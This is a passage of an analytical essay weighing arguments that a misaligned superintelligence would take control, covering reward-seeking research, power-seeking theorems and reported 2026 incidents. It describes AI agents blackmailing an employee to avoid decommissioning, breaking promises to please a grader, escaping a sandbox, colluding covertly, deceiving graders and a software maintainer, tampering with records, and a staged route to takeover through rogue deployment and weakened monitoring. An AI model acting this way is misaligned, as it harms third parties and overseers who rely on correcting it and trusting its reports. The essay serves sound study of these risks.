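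Some philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis because they think there are moral truths that would move any fully rational mind. Even if they are right, training might not produce a mind that is rational in that sense. But the thesis is only about what is possible, not how likely it is. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare is just as possible as one devoted to paperclips. The thesis therefore removes one reason for optimism, but it does not justify near-certainty of disaster.

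### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky cites human beings as evidence that selection produces the wrong goals. Natural selection favoured gene variants only according to how many copies of themselves they left, yet hardly anyone wants to maximise the number of copies of their genes. People want sex, sweet food, friendship, status and the welfare of their own children, because in ancestral conditions those desires led to surviving offspring. When contraception allowed people to have sex without having children, many chose to. Yudkowsky concludes in *AGI Ruin* that even very strong selection on a simple, exact criterion doesn't create a mind that pursues that criterion.

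Pope and Belrose reply that evolution had much cruder tools than developers have. It selected genes, which build a brain and its basic drives and leave the rest to learning. It never adjusted the connections in someone's brain after a bad decision, which is roughly what training does to a neural network at every step. Evolution also didn't choose what people experienced. No ancestral human practised turning down contraception, whereas developers can foresee a temptation, write thousands of examples of it and discard a model that responds badly. Pope thinks learning within a single lifetime is a better comparison for training.

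Another difference, which may matter even more, is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, while language models are trained on a great deal of text about honesty, kindness and what people want from an assistant. No mutation could have made early humans care about fitness directly, so selection had to work through simpler things, such as a taste for sugar.

The evolution analogy still proves that a selection process can produce minds with goals other than the one it selects for. But it is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, and each difference between evolution and AI training makes it less relevant. Pessimists can fairly answer that better tools help only where developers can tell good behaviour from bad. Developers can train against a behaviour they have thought of, such as using contraception, but a superintelligence would have options that no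 developer had thought of.

### Understanding values and acting on them

Language models learn to predict human writing before anyone trains them to pursue a goal. To predict how a letter of apology continues, a model needs some grasp of promises, guilt and hurt feelings. Rewarding a few kind answers might strengthen a concept of kindness that the model already has, which could change its behavior even in situations the training didn't include.

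The best evidence that traits spread in this way came from a 2025 experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure computer code, and it began to behave badly in general. It advised a bored user to try expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a follow-up, a model that had learned 19th-century names for birds began to express 19th-century opinions about women.

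Some safety researchers, including Yudkowsky, speculated that this was very good news. They had feared that training on examples would produce good behaviour only in small areas of a mind that was otherwise misaligned. If one kind of bad behaviour leads to others, perhaps good behaviour spreads too. But a few poor examples can also undo the good behaviour. Astral Codex Ten adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI might eventually settle on consistent principles of its own, which people might not like.

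Pessimists answer that understanding human values is different from being motivated by them. A con artist understands a victim's hopes and uses that knowledge to steal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to understand people perfectly, so a chatbot's fluent discussion of ethics is not evidence against their view. Pretraining also supplies other concepts, including that of a grader. If a network can represent both "what my developers want" and "what the grader rewards", training might attach its behaviour to either.

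Other optimists think approximately good values would be enough. People's values differ, but most people wouldn't exterminate their neighbours for a small gain. Similarly, they argue, an AI that was ordinarily decent and let people correct it could have many flaws without causing a catastrophe.

The usual objection is that powerful optimisation magnifies small errors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, examines a common one: people specifying a reward mix what they want for its own sake with what they want as a means. Suppose a hospital's AI can earn up to 100 points for its patients' health, plus 0.01 points for each medical test, since tests usually help. A few hundred tests a day would add only a few points. But a system that could arrange a million tests would earn 10,000 points from them, and the patients' health would barely affect its total.

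The harm depends on whether the system maximizes its score and whether people can still change the reward when they notice the piles of tests. An AI with approximately the right values is therefore much safer if those values include a willingness to accept correction. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, implies that many AIs would have a motive to resist correction.

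### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic has tested how far good behaviour carries over to new situations. In one fictional scenario, an AI agent learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed the employee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause and possible remedies.

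They concluded that the cause was mainly a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had been ordinary chat, so when Claude acted as an agent with tools, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about treacherous machines. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. On this account, nobody chose the bad behaviour, but it came from familiar human writing.

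They then compared several kinds of extra training. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved afterwards, averaged over scenarios of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
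| The same, with thoughtful ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The 15 percent figure supports the premise, because about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in situations very like the test made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior also supports it. The model was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Developers who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought they had fixed the problem.

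The advice data is the optimists' best evidence. In those conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI has no tools, so they look quite unlike the blackmail test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader alignment assessment. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 percent when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

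Another experiment tested how the reasons given for a model's preferences affect what it learns from being trained on them. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes how Chloe Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. Before this training, one copy read documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other read documents that attributed them to a concern for affordability. Afterwards, the first copy favoured pro-American policies, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

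The two copies learned different values from identical examples of behaviour, as the premise predicts. But Li and colleagues had chosen both sets of values in advance. When they used the same method to reduce blackmail and similar misconduct, the rate of misconduct fell from 54 to 7 percent in one open model and from 68 to 5 percent in another. They did not test whether the effect would survive reinforcement learning.

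OpenAI's results suggest that good traits can also spread through reinforcement learning itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* describes how the researchers mixed a small share of realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a model's usual training. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Health conversations alone made it less prone to cheat on tasks unrelated to health, and later attempts to train it into bad behaviour worked less well.

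The gains in *Teaching Claude Why* also lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

### Learning to please the grader

In reward hacking, a system gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, perhaps by tampering with the tests that check its code. The habit might stay limited to such cases, or the system might come to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and OpenAI, call this broader disposition reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves just like a loyal assistant whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

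Their test changes what the model believes. They make two copies of it and train each on roughly 9,200 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. If both copies write the same kind of code, the grader's preference has no special influence on them. If each copy follows the preference its documents gave the grader, the model is reward-seeking. Stating the preferences in a prompt would work less well, because models can recognise the test. One model wrote that it would follow the users' preference because graders would reward that.

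They tested the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of the four sets of tasks it wrongly indicated that the model trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader.

They then examined four saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve abilities and included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against every other party, but their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on some longer tasks.

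In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task it could not finish without the tool. A version from early in training broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the belief had a much larger effect. A test about falsifying records showed a similar pattern.

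The late version's written reasoning fits the pessimists' distinction between understanding what developers want and caring about it. In one example, it recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the grader would check whether the code ran, then made the promise and broke it. However, these were unfinished models with implanted beliefs, so the rates do not describe products that people use. The 9 percent figure also shows that a reward-seeker behaves rather well when it believes the grader rewards honesty, so the danger lies in cases where graders make mistakes or are absent.

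Anthropic found that a model can learn to cheat in training without behaving worse elsewhere. In August 2026, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst, most cheatable tasks they could find. "Hacker Opus" cheated readily, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, though Anthropic could get it to do such things by adding a notice that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. It seems to have learned one way of behaving for graded tasks and another for everything else. At least in this model, the goals that came from training did not apply everywhere, contrary to what the premise implies.

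Developers have since made reward hacking much rarer in their best models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test of 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 percent of the time. Models from several other companies had rates above 10 percent. So training can suppress the behaviour, but it is unclear whether the models have come to care about doing the task properly or have learned that graders now penalise cheating.

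### When reward-seeking spreads

Several researchers now borrow equations from evolutionary biology to predict which traits training will strengthen. The Price equation, applied to training, relates the change in how common a trait is to its covariance with the score:

change in trait ∝ Cov(score, trait)

If answers that show a trait tend to score higher, the trait spreads, even if the grader never checks for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation in which a trait that merely accompanied good actions became more common, while one that accompanied bad actions became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not become more or less common. Because nobody in the simulation rewarded the trait itself, this is the simplest form of the mechanism behind the claim that training gives AI systems goals nobody chose.

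The same mathematics may let developers see such changes coming. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of how one language model was trained, uses a related equation from population genetics. If answers showing a behaviour score g standard deviations above the alternatives, the behaviour's log odds L change at the rate

dL/dt = κη · g

The developers estimated κη, a constant for the training method, from a single run. Using it and measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, they predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A similar equation predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. Developers may therefore be able to foresee a goal that nobody chose, provided they know which behaviour to measure.

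*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a general framework for these selection pressures. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that a network less inclined to reward-seeking at the start needs more varied training before reward-seeking takes over.

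A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose each type of task has its own trick, which starts out a million times as likely as reward-seeking, and each round of training multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.2. If all 100 rounds use one type of task, its trick and reward-seeking grow equally, so the trick remains a million times as likely. If the rounds are split evenly among ten types of task, each trick succeeds in only ten rounds while reward-seeking succeeds in all 100. Reward-seeking ends up about 13 times as likely as any of the tricks.

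This seems to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, which recommends more varied safety training because it improved Claude's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But doing what the developers intend also works everywhere, as long as the graders reward it. Variety therefore favours both honesty and reward-seeking over narrow tricks, without favouring one of them over the other. Grading errors favour reward-seeking, because each time a grader rewards the wrong answer, a reward-seeking system gains an advantage over an honest one.

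Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives, closely related to reward-seeking, that training would favour equally, but says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can reduce the conflict between following instructions and scoring well with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this exercise. Cheating then no longer goes against instructions, so an obedient model can score as well as a reward-seeking one.

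On the shipwreck view, the most worrying possibility is a system that satisfies its grader only to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues say their measurement cannot distinguish such a system from one that values the reward itself. Their results show that training can produce and strengthen a disposition nobody chose, but they do not show that o3 had a hidden long-term aim.

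### From present models to superintelligence

Evidence from simple games and leading models shows that training does give AI systems dispositions nobody chose. The premise also holds that present techniques cannot reliably replace these dispositions with the intended ones, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Training on three million tokens of good advice, a tiny amount by modern standards, removed nearly all of one kind of misconduct. But nobody has shown that this remedy works in every situation that matters.

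Testing alone cannot settle this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that developers cannot test a model in every possible environment, so they rely on samples. Models are also getting better at noticing when a situation is artificial. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Models with better test results still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are informative.

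A superintelligence would widen the gap in two ways. It would have opportunities that no present model has had, such as a realistic chance to escape human correction permanently, and a model's good behaviour without such opportunities is weak evidence of how it would behave with them. Its work would also be harder for people to judge. If harder work leads graders to make more mistakes, selection will favour reward-seeking more strongly just as the stakes rise. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how their methods perform as models grow, and they write that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved. There is a separate dispute about whether an alignment method would still work after a sudden jump in ability.

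Future systems may also learn differently. In Shapira's interview *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, defends his forecast that a "brain-like" kind of AI will succeed today's language models and be ruthless by default. A system that learned mainly by pursuing rewards, with little imitation of people, would lose much of the advantage that models like Claude get from human writing. Both Claude's good behaviour and o3's broken promises would then be poor evidence about superintelligence.

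## The claim that a misaligned superintelligence would take control and succeed

A system with an unintended goal leads to catastrophe only if it tries to take control from people and succeeds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave these two steps separate probabilities in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. The steps need separate arguments because a system might try and fail, or might never try even if it could succeed.

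### Different goals, same means

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered what could go wrong with a robot whose only goal was to win at chess. It couldn't win games while switched off, so it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. It would also have a reason to get more computing power, by breaking into other machines if necessary. Omohundro expected almost any capable goal-directed system to behave this way unless its designers took steps to prevent it.

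Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed five things that would help with nearly any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. This adds to the orthogonality thesis because people who cannot predict a system's final goal may still be able to predict that it will resist anyone who wants to switch it off, retrain it or use the same resources.

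But a useful thing is not always worth taking by force. Nearly everyone could use more money, yet very few people rob banks. Whether someone tries it depends on their chance of success, what happens if they fail, and what else they care about.

### The power-seeking theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which they posted in 2019 and published in 2021. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

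Suppose an agent has two choices. One leads to shutdown, where it stays forever. The other leads to a hub, from which it can move on to any one of three end states. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. To represent complete ignorance of what the agent wants, give each of the four end states an independent random reward from the same distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four lie beyond the hub, so

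P(going to the hub is optimal) = 3/4

With n end states beyond the hub, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is n/(n + 1), or 99 percent if n is 99. Shutdown is only one outcome, and choosing it rules out all the others, so the agent can avoid it without placing any special value on survival.

The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards independently. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards to the four end states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, and a state beyond the hub gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues apply the same kind of counting to much larger environments. Roughly, if the options after one choice include a copy of all the options after another, the first choice is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second.

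They define the power of a state as the reward an agent could get from there by acting optimally, averaged over the possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The choice that gives an agent more power isn't always the better one. If a corridor leads to three rooms and a side door leads more quickly to two of them, then for a patient agent the corridor has a power of 3/4 and the side door 2/3. But an agent in any hurry will use the side door whenever one of its two rooms is the best, which happens two times in three. An appendix to the paper proves this with a counterexample that has the same two power values.

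*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem to agents that are not optimal. The extended version covers many ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting, such as the reward function, could redirect the agent from one outcome to another. Turner has nevertheless warned against reading the original theorem as a prediction about trained networks, because training does not produce optimal policies.

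### Trained goals are not random draws

The figure of 3/4 depends on knowing nothing about the agent's goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. If training a system to accept shutdown works 95 percent of the time and leaves a random goal the other 5 percent, the chance that the system prefers the hub is 0.05 × 3/4, or just under 4 percent. Whether 95 percent is realistic depends on how well training works, which the theorem doesn't address. Training also encourages agents to avoid shutdown, because developers reward them for finishing long, difficult tasks, and an agent can't finish a task after someone has switched it off.

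In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a rational agent's desires are random. Gallow finds that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as resources, and concludes that the three biases only weakly support Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe.

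Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even the claim that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent that drops a goal doesn't break this rule by failing to pursue it afterwards. They may be right about what rationality means, but that offers little reassurance about AI. A system that wants a certain outcome next year can foresee that retraining would make the outcome less likely, and can resist now, while it still has the goal.

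David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to results like Turner's. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that none of the leading defences of the convergence thesis establishes a version strong enough to predict that AI would disempower humanity. In the toy case, an agent that goes to the hub keeps three options open and harms nobody. Taking over the world would also keep options open, but it would be a dangerous gamble for any system that might lose.

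A little arithmetic makes the gamble clearer. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the system, a failed one 0, and continued cooperation with people v. If p is the chance of success, trying is the better choice only when

p > v

A system that gets 90 percent of what it wants by cooperating should try to take control only if it is more than 90 percent sure of winning. This is reassuring about weak systems and systems with modest goals. But even a small gain would justify the attempt for a superintelligence that was almost certain to win. The bias Gallow describes against leaving things to chance would then favour takeover, because people are unpredictable. So whether a system would try to take control depends partly on whether it would succeed.

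### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in July 2026 provided the debate's first substantial evidence that didn't come from invented scenarios. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* described a single agent that had escaped from a test environment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had secretly collaborated, and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

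OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises, each of which required using a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. Many of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed with one another.

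The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. But they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task without solving it. They believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the code, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Most of their attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader didn't check the method, so breaking into the company didn't improve their scores.

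The agents got internet access, used stolen passwords and took administrator control of other people's computers without being asked. They did so because these steps seemed useful, as Omohundro would have expected. OpenAI reports that some agents turned from their own tasks to gathering access, information and credentials that might help the group.

They also recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. Yet Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the agents active on the message board during the main attack joined it. A handful considered telling a human, but none did.

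Some details fit badly with a drive for power. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help others. An agent trying to ensure its own survival would not do that, though the group might still count as preserving itself. One of the main coordinators seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection to the test. A system that wanted lasting power would have had strong reason to keep its access. The agents also tampered with their own records, but in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the grader, not people.

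OpenAI blames the agents' persistence on impossible tasks, cheating for reward, unauthorised communication, and tendency to adopt goals from other agents. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. On this account, the causes were bad training and missing safeguards, which developers can fix.

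The independent findings have weaknesses. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although the investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what their report notes. The investigators had too many records to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of them. They could not rule out that the model had misled them.

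### The attack on an open-source project

The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

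In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence in the task.

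The setup partly explains the behaviour. AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so it didn't have to escape from anything. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules, and nobody had specifically told the agent not to manipulate people. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond them.

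It was also unclear at first whether the agent thought the people were real. In October, AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reported a replay in which AISI told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This weakens the claim that Mythos 5 was only playing a game. It also clearly shows that the model could recognise a harm without being motivated to avoid it.

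Critics can still say that both groups of agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power over people. In four other incidents, Claude reached the real internet during tests that were supposed to be simulations, which Anthropic describes as recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months before July, found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

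Omohundro and Bostrom never claimed that AI would want power for its own sake, so the absence of that desire doesn't count against them. The two incidents support their weaker claim, that capable systems will sometimes use harmful means nobody requested, but not the stronger claim that such systems will try to gain permanent control over humanity. The tasks lasted days at most, and the agents showed no aims beyond them.

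### Would it win?

MIRI's argument that a misaligned superintelligence would win starts with the speed of its hardware. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times. Nobody knows how much faster than a person a superintelligence would think, but at 10,000 times human speed it would do 27 years of thinking in a day. It could also copy itself onto any suitable computer, and each copy could immediately share what it learned with the rest. Above all, it would be better than people at strategy, science and persuasion, so it would find moves that people had not thought to defend against.

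In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky suggests that such a system could design proteins, order them from laboratories by email, and trick someone into mixing them to make tiny self-copying machines that kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this as a lower bound because he expects a superintelligence to think of something better. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against the best program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

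Chess favors this argument, however, because both sides start with equal forces, the rules are complete, and no player has to run an experiment. An AI would start with no army, no factories and no legal rights, and it could not calculate everything in advance. The physicist and blogger titotal looked into the tiny machines in 2023 and found that decades of research had achieved little more than moving a few atoms at a time under special laboratory conditions. A superintelligence might do far better, but it would probably need to experiment, and experiments take time, equipment and usually people.

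The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turn this into a general objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that intelligence alone provides little of it. Human brains have hardly changed in tens of thousands of years, while human power has grown enormously through tools, knowledge and institutions. People adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took around 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly, with companies and governments giving it important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones.

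They also argue that an AI which pursued its instructions by absurdly harmful means would do so in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. The July incidents partly support this argument, because the harmful behaviour did show up in tests. But the models involved were among the most capable in the world, and they had become extremely useful without first losing the tendency to break into other people's systems.

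An AI would also inherit human tools and knowledge, so it wouldn't have to develop them from scratch. And people might hand over the power it lacked. Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) describes how this could happen without any miraculous weapon.

1. Agents set up a hidden group of copies inside an AI company, which researchers call a rogue deployment.
2. They weaken the company's monitoring and security.
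3. The company keeps building more capable models, and the hidden agents recruit them.
4. The company hands over more of its work, until the agents control the development of future AI.
5. Governments and armies come to depend on these systems, which can then seize power by force.

She writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to full takeover. She expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within six months, which is a much smaller claim than predicting a takeover in that time. Part of the argument about slow adoption also doesn't apply to her route. Hospitals and power stations may take decades to rely on AI, but METR found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies that build it.

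In early 2026, METR judged that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. A takeover would require strategic judgement, stealth and the ability to anticipate opponents, and the agents were noticeably weaker at these than at programming. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

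Titotal argues that the first systems to try a takeover would probably fail. Early versions of complicated software are full of faults, and an AI with strange goals would probably have strange gaps in its abilities too. A failed attempt would warn people and might give them a chance to learn from it. MIRI replies that a sufficiently intelligent system would know it was too weak and would wait. But this requires every earlier, weaker system to wait as well, and the agents of July 2026 didn't. Their behaviour gave people warning, but people had to recognise it. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, three days after the behaviour began. OpenAI was slower. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board, but the company didn't connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face until July 20.

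### Could it kill everyone?

A superintelligence could take control without killing everyone, and human extinction is physically difficult to bring about. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, examines nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. It concludes that even a full nuclear exchange would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, some of them in remote places, and an AI seeking extinction would still have to find them. Heating the planet enough to kill everyone would take industrial quantities of powerful greenhouse gases.

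The RAND researchers could not rule out an AI causing human extinction through disease or global heating, but they thought it would need four things. It would have to intend to kill everyone, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep itself running without them. An AI that killed the people who ran its power stations and chip factories would soon stop running, so it would first need robots that could replace them, which would give people more time to notice.

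These are good reasons to doubt a sudden attack by an AI only slightly more capable than humans. They apply less to a superintelligence that had already taken control. Once it controlled the factories, the police and the weapons, it could take as long as it needed to find the survivors, and enough industry would heat the planet as a side effect.

### Would it spare people?

An AI that took control might have no reason to kill anyone. MIRI usually answers that it wouldn't need to hate people to use the materials and energy they live on. The AI would also have a reason to stop people permanently, because they might build a rival superintelligence.

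The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that an AI would give up very little by leaving humanity alone. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would need only a very slight preference for human survival to leave people their share. It might pick up such a preference from human writing, or keep people alive in case it later met some other power that cared about them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare the AI to a nation state that seeks power, which doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people living in them.

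Yudkowsky replies that a very small sacrifice is still a sacrifice. In 2024 he pointed out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune was about 77 dollars, and that nobody could expect the luxury-goods billionaire to hand over that money just because he would hardly miss it. The example shows that wealth alone doesn't make someone generous. But Christiano's argument is about a system that cares slightly about people, and plenty of rich people who care slightly about strangers give away far more than 77 dollars. The disagreement therefore depends on whether training leaves any concern for people in the system's goals. Even a trace would make extinction much less likely, though an AI might satisfy it in a way people would hate, such as keeping a few thousand of them in comfortable captivity.

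Christiano's argument therefore counts mainly against the claim that everyone would die. People who survived only because an AI allowed it would still have lost their power over the future, and on the shipwreck view, that is also a catastrophe.

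## The claim that the first failure would be final

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail, finding the cause and repairing it. This works only if someone survives each failure. If a misaligned superintelligence could take control permanently, the first such failure would be final, and nobody could apply what they learned from it.

Yudkowsky calls the first use of an AI that could do this the "first critical try". In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that most of the danger comes from having only one such try. He thinks that people would work out which alignment ideas were any good if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. His argument has four steps.

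1. Developers cannot train an AI by letting it kill people and then lowering its score. They have to train and test it where its mistakes do no lasting harm.
2. At some point they will run a system that could take control if it tried.
3. This system will differ from the ones they tested, because it will be more capable and have options that the others lacked.
4. Its good behaviour must therefore carry over to conditions that nobody has tested. If it doesn't, nobody can go back and fix the mistake.

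Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that some first tries are nothing to worry about. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water gets no second chance if it contains a deadly poison, but that is very unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things, such as landing on the Moon, right the first time by practising in less dangerous conditions that are similar enough to teach them what they need to know.

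A failure would not be likely just because it would be final. Pessimists must also show that practice on weaker AI would be a poor guide to stronger AI.

### The King Lear problem

Shakespeare's King Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and learns what they really think of him only once he has no power. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, sees a similar problem in testing AI. Developers can retrain a system or shut it down during testing, which would give a system with its own aim a reason to behave well then, though the same aim would give it a reason to behave badly if it later had a real chance to take control.

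Volkswagen deceived regulators in much this way. It programmed its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company because they could test the cars on real roads and understand the device used to cheat. The equivalent test for an AI would be giving it a real chance to take over the world. Developers can stage a fake chance instead, but the result means little if the system recognises that the chance is fake.

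If researchers train an AI system not to deceive and then catch it lying less often, it may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection. Karnofsky compares this problem to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators found that he had used drugs throughout his career.

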